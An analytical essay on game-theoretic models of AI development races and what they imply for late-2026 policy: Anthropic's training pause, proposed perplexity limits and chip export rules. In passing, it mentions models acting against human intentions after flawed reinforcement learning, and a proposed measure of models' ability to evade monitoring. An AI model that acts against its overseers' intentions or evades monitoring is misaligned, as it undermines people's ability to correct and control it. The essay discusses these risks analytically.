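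Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so its expected payoff rises by seε/μ. The extra risk lowers that payoff by ε/n, because the team's safety matters only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) therefore both reduce safety.

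The teams' safety levels are strategic complements. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each chooses 0.5. If one raised its safety to 0.6, the other would respond with 0.56, and if one lowered it to 0.4, the other would respond with 0.47. These reactions enlarge the effect of any policy that changes incentives. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a team facing an unchanged rival raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.67, but when both teams react to each other, they end up at full safety. Lower enmity would therefore help even without complementarity, but much less. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

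They also compare what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams are more careful. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

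| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of capability μ | Disaster risk, no information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, but publishing capabilities can be better or worse than keeping them private. Mergers generally reduce risk, but they can increase it when information is private. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this situation and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

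### When the better team may lose

In that model, the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the same payoffs for two countries but add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the countries' capabilities minus their safety levels, country 1 wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

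When capabilities are public, the first-order condition implies that if a rival changes its safety by one unit, a country's best response moves in the same direction by 1 − e(1 − P), unless it is already at a limit. This amount is always positive, so the safety levels are complements. With e = 1, two evenly matched countries each follow half of the other's change, while a country that is almost sure to lose hardly reacts, like the trailing laboratory in the two-step race.

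Evenly matched countries each choose a safety level of 2/(me), or full safety if this exceeds 1. With e = 1, safety is 0.5 when m = 4 and 0.25 when m = 8.

When countries publish their capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close cut safety sharply. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is safer than private information until m, the decisiveness of small leads, reaches about 6. The case for secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice* thus depends on small leads being decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that m is difficult to measure.

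They illustrate its role with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American programme had become faster and more secretive. That fits the model, although the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity and urgency regardless of m.

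Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. If neither country knows its capability, both choose less safety than they would if only the winner could cause one. Each country bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, a lower chance of winning, but provides only part of the safety that protects the prize.

### What cheaper compute does

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If it spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, its odds of not causing a disaster are proportional to

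X_s^α / X_p^(θβ).

Here α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. When the players are identical, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction states this condition the wrong way round.)

Suppose that α = β = 0.5 and every player doubles both kinds of spending. If θ = 2, the odds of safety are multiplied by 0.71, so cheap compute is dangerous. If θ = 0.5, they are multiplied by 1.19, so cheap compute improves safety. This result depends on how the technology scales and does not require complementarity.

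When performance is held fixed, whether safety choices are complements depends on who can cause a disaster. If every player can, the choices are complements, as in the earlier example where a failure at either laboratory causes a disaster. If only the winner can, a rival's safety doesn't affect how much a player gains from its own.

By contrast, extra performance by a rival raises the stronger player's gain from its own performance and lowers the weaker player's. A policy that helps one side can therefore push the two players in opposite directions. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to a single player brings the chance of a safe outcome close to one, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy, however, can make a safe outcome less likely. Even subsidising the player with the greater fear of disaster often lowers safety, because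 its rival takes less care in order to keep up.

The claim about very large subsidies assumes the prize is fixed. A player that valued higher performance for its own sake might use the subsidy to build a more powerful system. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model at many parameter values, so the claims are numerical regularities, not theorems.

Other static work concerns market structure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. The firms are in a takeoff that unfolds over time, but the model fixes the share of research each devotes to speed, so they cannot react to a change in who is ahead.

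### Many rounds without foresight

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes W rounds of safe work to finish. A safe player has a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player has no such cost and moves at speed v > 1. Players share a benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize B. A player that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time loses everything with probability p/2. In each round, monitors catch an unsafe player with probability f, and a player who is caught earns nothing for that round.

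Players are always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe players choose safety in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. None of the players look ahead. In a population of 100, players compare payoffs and tend to copy those who did better, with occasional random changes. The results describe which strategies are common in the long run.

If the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Payoffs here are per round, in units of B/W. Two safe players earn 1/2 each, and two unsafe players earn (1 − p)v/2 each. If one player is safe and the other is unsafe, the unsafe player earns (1 − p)v and the safe one earns nothing. The table shows how much a player gains by being safe instead of unsafe when v = 1.5.

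| Disaster risk p | Gain from safety, safe rival | Gain from safety, unsafe rival | What spreads | What pays best if all do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.70 | −0.60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.375 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | −0.225 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.075 | Safe | Safe |

If p is above 1 − 1/v, here 0.33, everyone does better when all are safe, but imitation favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), here 0.78. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when p is between these two values, is unnecessary when p is higher and does harm when p is lower. The range in which regulation helps widens with more than two teams.

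The choices also change from substitutes to complements at the lower threshold, 0.33. Below it, a player gives up less by being safe when its rival is unsafe, while above it, safety is more attractive when the rival is also safe.

The upper threshold depends on the assumption that players imitate. At p = 0.9, safety is the best reply to a safe rival, but being unsafe is the best reply to an unsafe one. Two laboratories that reason about each other could therefore both remain unsafe because each expects the other to be. Imitation moves the population toward safety because safety earns more on average against an even mix of both types. So the claim that very dangerous races need no regulation would not hold for forward-looking players.

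In long races, the benefit earned each round matters more than the distant prize, and monitoring becomes important. If c = 1, b = 4, v = 1.5 and monitors catch unsafe players half the time, imitation favours safety even when p is zero. But whenever p is below one third, players would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues infer that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such races, for instance through lighter monitoring. However, they measure welfare by the racers' average payoff, and the case for encouraging risk would be weaker if a disaster also harmed outsiders.

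This model has multiple rounds but lacks the dynamics of a multi-stage race. No strategy depends on who is ahead. Even the conditional strategy responds to the rival's last move, whether the rival leads or trails. A player that is always unsafe leads a safe one from start to finish.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related game for experiments in which position matters. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasts nine on average. The player with the most progress wins the prize, but unsafe moves raise that player's own risk of losing everything.

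*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how pairs of people played such a race when the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe play arose from participants' own early choices, their opponents' behaviour and fear of falling behind, not from attitudes to risk alone. Participants who trailed thus took more risk, whereas laggards in many step-by-step races give up. Trailing participants had an easy way to catch up, because an unsafe move immediately brought more progress and a higher payoff. Fear of falling behind is also hard to separate from retaliation, because each unsafe move by an opponent both provokes the player and puts them further behind.

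### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rival governments that look ahead. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each has a fixed probability of rising one level, so the one behind can catch up or overtake by luck. Each government then decides whether to deploy the technology and in which version. A version at the limit of its knowledge is more likely to win than a weaker version it understands better, but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe.

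The winner receives 0, the loser −e, and both receive −1 after a disaster. Stafford and colleagues take the two knowledge levels as the state and look for symmetric Markov perfect equilibria. When there are several equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk.

A close race can be safer or more dangerous than a lopsided one. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits, and risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and even the laggard's technology has a good chance of winning, the laggard gambles. Catching up then lowers the risk, because a government that knows more can reach the same performance more safely. But in the one-shot model with public capabilities, a smaller gap always makes the leader less careful.

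In this model, restraint is a strategic complement when incentives are intermediate, meaning that each government refrains from the riskier deployment only if it expects the other to refrain too. A leader is also more willing to wait now if it expects both sides to be cautious after the laggard catches up, because losing its lead would then harm it less.

Making the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In an example with e = 0.3, let x be the chance that a government causes a disaster by deploying the most powerful version it can build. If x is above about 20%, neither government deploys anything while one is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. If x is below about 17%, both always deploy their most powerful versions. An improvement that lowers x from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall risk. Further improvements reduce the risk again, because both governments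 are already deploying the most powerful versions they can.

Gaps in capability also affect whether rivals can make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, such a deal requires that the two not be too close in capability.

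### Stopping for good

In 2026 Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which each firm can see its rival's progress. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) assumes that two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and that stopping is permanent. Profits rise with a firm's own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier creates a hazard λ of a disaster that ends all profits, and the hazard disappears when both firms have stopped. The firms' log profits have increasing differences in their technologies, so a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress.

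The frontier provably never passes the first point at which one more step, with the rival's technology frozen, raises profits at a rate no greater than λ. Beyond this point, a firm left racing alone would want to stop, so a firm that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too. A lower limit is the point at which a monopolist would stop.

Suppose that a year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10%, a year of its rival's lowers them by 5%, and the yearly hazard of a disaster is 0.5% for each year of progress so far. Both limits are then 20 years, when the hazard reaches 10%. If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop after 10 years, because joint progress adds only 5% a year to profits. Without that commitment, one firm's stopping still leads its rival to stop, but only at 20 years, well after the point both would prefer. The chance of a disaster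 is 63% in equilibrium and 22% with the commitment.

The result holds only if firms can observe each other quickly and reliably. If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long random delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With shorter delays both eventually stop, but each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

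Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof. Making detection faster still can then restore that equilibrium. So more transparency is not always better, even though perfect transparency guarantees an end to the race in this model.

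### Slowing down and speeding up again

The other model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows firms to pause and restart. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. A hazard exists whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, even if it has paused. The state consists of both firms' capabilities and the threshold. Development has no direct cost, and a firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's and α is larger than β.

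Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Both firms are at the threshold and hold their speed to 0.5, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Compared with racing at full speed, they give up 5% a year in profit growth and avoid the hazard, so pacing together is better for both if the hazard is above 5% a year. But a firm whose rival will race whatever happens gives up 10% a year in growth by slowing down alone, so slowing down is better for it only if the hazard is above 10% a year.

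Below 5%, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 5% and 10%, both are equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. The general theorem also covers a hazard that grows with distance from the threshold, by replacing the varying hazard with an equivalent constant rate.

In the pacing equilibrium, if one firm is ahead at the threshold and chooses to pace, the laggard continues at full speed until it catches up, and then both slow down. Comparing their speeds during the catch-up period would therefore show no sign of complementarity. The leader accepts this because it expects joint restraint afterwards. The laggard also has a reason to hurry, since slowing down would make waiting less attractive to the leader. If the safety threshold is far behind, the leader does not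 wait at all.

Two kinds of safety progress have opposite effects in the model. If researchers reduce the hazard above the threshold from 11% to 4%, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, so the firms race and a disaster is certain in the long run. If researchers instead make the threshold rise faster, with g = 0.7, the two cut-offs fall from 5% and 10% to 3% and 6%, and pacing can be an equilibrium even with a hazard of 4%. Lowering the risk for a given lead over safety encourages racing, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, while faster safety research reduces what firms lose by staying within the threshold.

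Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see a rival's system only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can use the lag to build a lead in secret before its rival responds by racing. With a discount rate of 20% and the other numbers as before, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 1.4 years if the hazard is 6%, and up to 4.3 years if it is 7.5%. If the hazard is above 10%, they can sustain pacing with any lag.

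Transparency thus helps here, because firms choose repeatedly and each knows that its rival can respond to what it sees. It often hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learn each other's capabilities before making a single irreversible choice. They can then tell how close the race is, but they cannot use that information to enforce restraint.

### Assumptions compared

The last column of the table refers to safety levels in the one-shot models and to holding back or stopping in the later ones.

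| Model | Do players respond to the state? | Does learning accumulate? | Can the lead change? | Are the choices complements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, one choice | No | No | Yes |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | No, one choice | No | No, but the weaker side can win by luck | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | No, one choice | No | No | If every player can cause a disaster |
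| Han and colleagues | Only to the rival's last move | Steps add up, but later ones get no easier | No | In short races, if disaster risk is high enough |
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at a fixed average rate | Yes, by luck | For intermediate incentives |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Yes | Yes, until a firm stops | A lead opens when one firm stops and never reverses | Yes, once risk is high |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes | Yes, at a speed each firm chooses | Yes, though in the pacing equilibrium the laggard only draws level | Yes, for intermediate hazards |

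None of these models lets laboratories choose to build up a stock of safety knowledge. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the timing of deployment, likewise takes the speed of safety learning as given and equal for all players, and leaves the choice of safety investment to later work. Including that choice could change whether firms respond to each other's safety efforts by doing more or less. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, research that raised the threshold would protect both firms, so each might spend less on it when the other spent more, even while their decisions to hold back remained complements.

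## Safety policy in a long AI race: which one-shot conclusions carry over

Proposals to slow AI development usually rest on a prediction about how competitors will react. These predictions are easiest to defend for a one-shot race, where no developer can pull ahead, copy a rival or use its current system to build the next one. AI developers in late 2026 can do all three, though the evidence for this ranges from measurements to informed guesses.

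### Feedback, gaps and leaks

AI systems now speed up the research that produces their successors. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The estimate comes from an index of benchmark scores that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the scores give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

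AI's share of the acceleration is more uncertain. METR guesses it is about 80%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is consistent with METR's guess, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Outsiders cannot check much of the underlying evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

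Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires roughly a doubling of the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

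Feedback of this kind makes an early lead harder to reverse. Suppose the first step in the worked two-step race is a system that lets its owner work 1.7 times as fast for the same spending. Two evenly placed laboratories then start with an effort of 2.22 instead of 1.70. After the first success, the leader's effort is 5.51 and the trailing laboratory's is 1.41. The trailing laboratory wins about 10% of the time, compared with 16% without feedback.

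Followers nevertheless remain fairly close by public measures. Most comparisons are between closed models, which customers can use only through their developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones.

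| Comparison | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on the same date | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

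The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which favours open models, says the gap "resets every release cycle". As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap in actual capability could be larger than any of these figures.

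The top model changes often, but the lead may stay with one developer. In Raschka's data, Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's score 177 days before 3 December, Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 93 days before, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on that day. All three are Anthropic models, but these dates don't show whether another developer led in between.

Some of what a leader learns reaches its followers. If the leader releases its model's weights, rivals get the finished model, and they can also train their own systems on a model's answers (distillation). Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Lifland and colleagues forecast that China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated AI researcher, and perhaps its weights. The lag figures do not show how much of the followers' progress comes from leaks.

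Developers also commit to computing power in advance. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. To the extent that Anthropic cannot resell this capacity or use it to serve customers, its position is closer to Loury's race, where firms pay up front and may spend less when a rival is faster.

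### When one developer holds back

In Lee and Wilde's race, a laboratory that holds back also slows its rival, because the rival now has less to lose by waiting. Landymore (2026) reports an example of restraint in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

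The two-step race shows how a rival might react to a six-week pause if it knows the length in advance. While the other laboratory is idle, the rival's value W changes only because the end of the pause is approaching. With s for the time left, in years, and a discount rate of 1,

dW/ds = h² − W, where h = (A − W)/2.

As before, A is the rival's value after its own next success, and A also depends on s. Working backward from the end of the pause gives the rival's effort on the first day.

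| Rival's position | Effort without a pause | Effort on the first day of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Level, one step left each | 3.59 | 3.14 |
| Leading, one step left against two | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Level, two steps left each | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| Trailing, two steps left against one | 1.21 | 1.57 |

The one-shot prediction holds for a rival one step from the prize. A rival with two steps left has a reason to hurry, because completing the first during the pause would let it start the last while the other laboratory was still idle. This incentive has little effect if the two laboratories are level, but it raises a trailing rival's effort by about 30%.

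As with the doubled costs in the earlier example, the increase in the trailing rival's effort depends on the leader's restraint continuing after the rival has caught up. If the leader resumed work as soon as the rival caught up, the rival's effort would fall slightly, to 1.15. But a fixed pause is easier to announce and verify than one that ends when a rival catches up, and a laboratory may need the full six weeks for its safety work however close its rivals are.

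Leakage favours restraint. If followers learn mainly from the leader's releases, delaying a release by six weeks also delays their chance to copy it by six weeks. This would slow them even if their own effort stayed the same, so a slower follower would not prove strategic complementarity.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait targets the feedback between AI and AI research. In Raschka's data, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached their respective marks 84 days apart. If work on each model could begin only once the previous one was available to help, the wait would lengthen this interval to 98 days and reduce the pace by 14%, its largest possible effect. The real effect is probably smaller because work on successive models overlaps.

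In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although they also want limits. Their reasons are that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems.

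Two rival companies called for limits within hours of each other, but this does not show that one company's restraint influenced the other. To test the prediction, we would need to know how much rivals spent on research before and after Anthropic's delay, and what else changed. To apply the theory, we would also need to know how many steps remain, which benchmark scores do not measure. Without this information, it is unclear which row of the table applies.

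### A limit that applies to everyone

A common standard avoids the problem of a rival that doesn't slow down. If every laboratory has to reduce its effort in a one-shot race, the pace falls, and complementarity makes each laboratory less inclined to resist. Altman and Brockman propose a standard that, as Constantin (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, would have AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

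Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower figure means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but objected to relying on pretraining loss alone. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) describes his evidence in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but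 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could stop the less capable model first.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by training models so that the loss looks worse but the model stays as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be very capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. They expect auditors to notice anything so obvious, but concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming the measure.

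Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would also give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan considers such a shift toward reinforcement learning dangerous because it may make models more likely to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

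A small model shows when this shift occurs. Suppose a laboratory makes progress p through pretraining and q through reinforcement learning, that each unit is worth 6, and that the cost is

p² + q² + 2σpq.

If σ is positive, the two activities compete for the same chips and staff. If it is negative, progress in one makes progress in the other cheaper. The table compares a laboratory without limits to one that is not allowed to make further progress in pretraining.

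| σ | Without the limit: pretraining, reinforcement learning | With the limit: pretraining, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| −0.25 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |

Total progress falls in both cases, but reinforcement learning speeds up when the activities compete and slows down when it depends on better pretraining. In the first row, the limit increases risk if progress through reinforcement learning is more than twice as dangerous per unit as progress through pretraining. Kaplan's objection therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured directly.

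In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their capability rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held at the closed frontier, a year under the limit would still bring about six months' worth of ordinary progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, especially if laboratories could improve their models only through later training and more computing power at answer time, because they might then make faster progress in these areas than they do now.

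Another problem is that laboratories could keep discovering better pretraining methods without applying them, then catch up quickly once the limit ended or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and add that others could steal the methods in the meantime. They still support the limit, arguing that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that the limit may last or end gradually. They would prefer to restrict progress in pretraining methods as well.

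A limit on capability also stops the leader first, so others can catch up. In the two-step race, suppose the leader has one step left and must wait until its rival also has only one. The trailing laboratory works at an effort of 0.95 and takes 1.05 years on average to catch up. Both then work at 3.59, and one wins after another 0.14 years on average. Without the limit, the race would have lasted 0.30 more years. The limit therefore makes the finish more intense but delays it by almost 0.9 years.

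The delay could reduce safety later. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, a leader is less careful if its lead is smaller. A limit that ends just as several laboratories reach it could create this situation, while one that rises only after safeguards improve, as Altman and Brockman propose, might prevent it.

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would have the standard use three measures besides pretraining loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These would make it harder for laboratories to shift effort to work the standard doesn't cover, but laboratories would have to agree on how to measure each one. The central conclusion from the one-shot race seems fairly robust here, since a binding limit still slows the activity it covers. Whether the limit also lowers risk depends on what laboratories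 do instead and what happens when it rises.

### Slowing the laggard

Slowing a follower can also be expected to reduce the pressure on the leader to rush. In a one-shot race, a slower rival makes waiting less dangerous for the leader, and a wider gap lets the leader take more care.

A recent American rule raises this question in practice. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese laboratories had used such data centres abroad to run chips they could not import.

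*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is one company's expectation about the worst case, and it concerns only the laggard's pace.

The calming effect carries over to the two-step race. If a restriction doubles the trailing laboratory's costs for the rest of the race, the leader's effort falls from 2.65 to 2.43, and the laggard's chance of drawing level before the leader wins falls from 31% to 16%. If the restriction ends once the laggard draws level, the leader's effort falls only to 2.52. In both cases, a weaker laggard makes the leader's current position more valuable but cannot change the prize.

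Slower copying can instead make the leader work harder if the leader earns money from each advance until others copy it. Suppose an advance brings in 10 a year, followers copy it at rate k, effort h costs h² and the discount rate is 1. An advance is then worth 10/(1 + k). The leader's best effort is half of that, so it rises as k falls.

This assumes that each advance adds to the leader's income even if followers have not yet copied the previous one. If instead the leader earns 10 a year for being ahead by any margin, it stops work until followers catch up and then races to regain the lead. The table shows how many advances the leader makes per year under each assumption.

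| Average time until followers copy an advance | Each advance earns extra | Only being ahead earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 12 months | 2.50 | 0.64 |

In the last column, slower copying means the leader pauses for longer after each advance but has more to gain from the next one. On net, the leader speeds up when the copying delay rises from three months to six, and slows down when it rises to twelve. A restriction on the laggard can therefore speed up the leader or slow it down, depending on how the leader earns its money and how far behind the laggard already is.

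AI developers probably care about both market income and a larger prize. Mozilla calculates that the best open model trails the closed leader by three points on a capability index and costs 60% as much. Customers therefore have a cheaper option that is nearly as capable, which suggests that the leader could gain a good deal from a longer lead. The prize model fits better, however, if a laboratory expects one decisive breakthrough to matter more than years of sales.

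Restrictions on followers affect more than the race between leaders. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, defends open models by citing, for example, a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models under a licence that keeps recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa also use a small model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. Krikorian writes that the people who built such models "own it", and none of them could have rented an equivalent.

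There is no direct evidence yet that the chip rule has changed the leader's behaviour. Raschka's figures are from two weeks after it took effect, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before. A longer lag in future could mean either that followers had slowed or that the leader had sped up. These would be especially hard to tell apart because METR's measurements show that Anthropic's acceleration began about a year before the rule.

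### Publishing progress

In one-shot models, publishing capabilities can increase or reduce risk, depending on details such as how decisive small leads are, but the direction is fixed once those details are settled. In a longer race, the same announcement can have opposite effects on two rivals.

Suppose a laboratory reveals that it has one step left when its rivals believed it had two. In the two-step race, a rival with one step left then speeds up, while a rival with two steps left slows down. If working harder leaves less time for safety, the disclosure can make the first rival less careful and the second more careful.

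OpenAI published its pretraining losses when Pachocki made his proposal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the losses differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but improved greatly by GPT-6.2 and further in an unreleased model. Competitors learned from these figures that OpenAI's pretraining had recently accelerated and that its best model was not yet public. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

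Disclosing how a laboratory made its progress has a different effect, because it helps others copy that progress. In the copying example, if disclosure shortens the average delay from six months to three and each advance earns extra, the leader's effort falls from 1.67 to 1.00. But followers advance faster, so the overall pace may still rise. In practice, the evidence that would best let outsiders judge how fast AI is improving itself may also be the most useful to competitors, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report illustrate.

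Disclosure can also support restraint by showing that others are keeping to an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can sustain a slower pace at intermediate levels of danger only if they detect a rival's progress soon enough to respond. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) makes a similar argument and calls for common measurements and incident reporting to improve "collective action".

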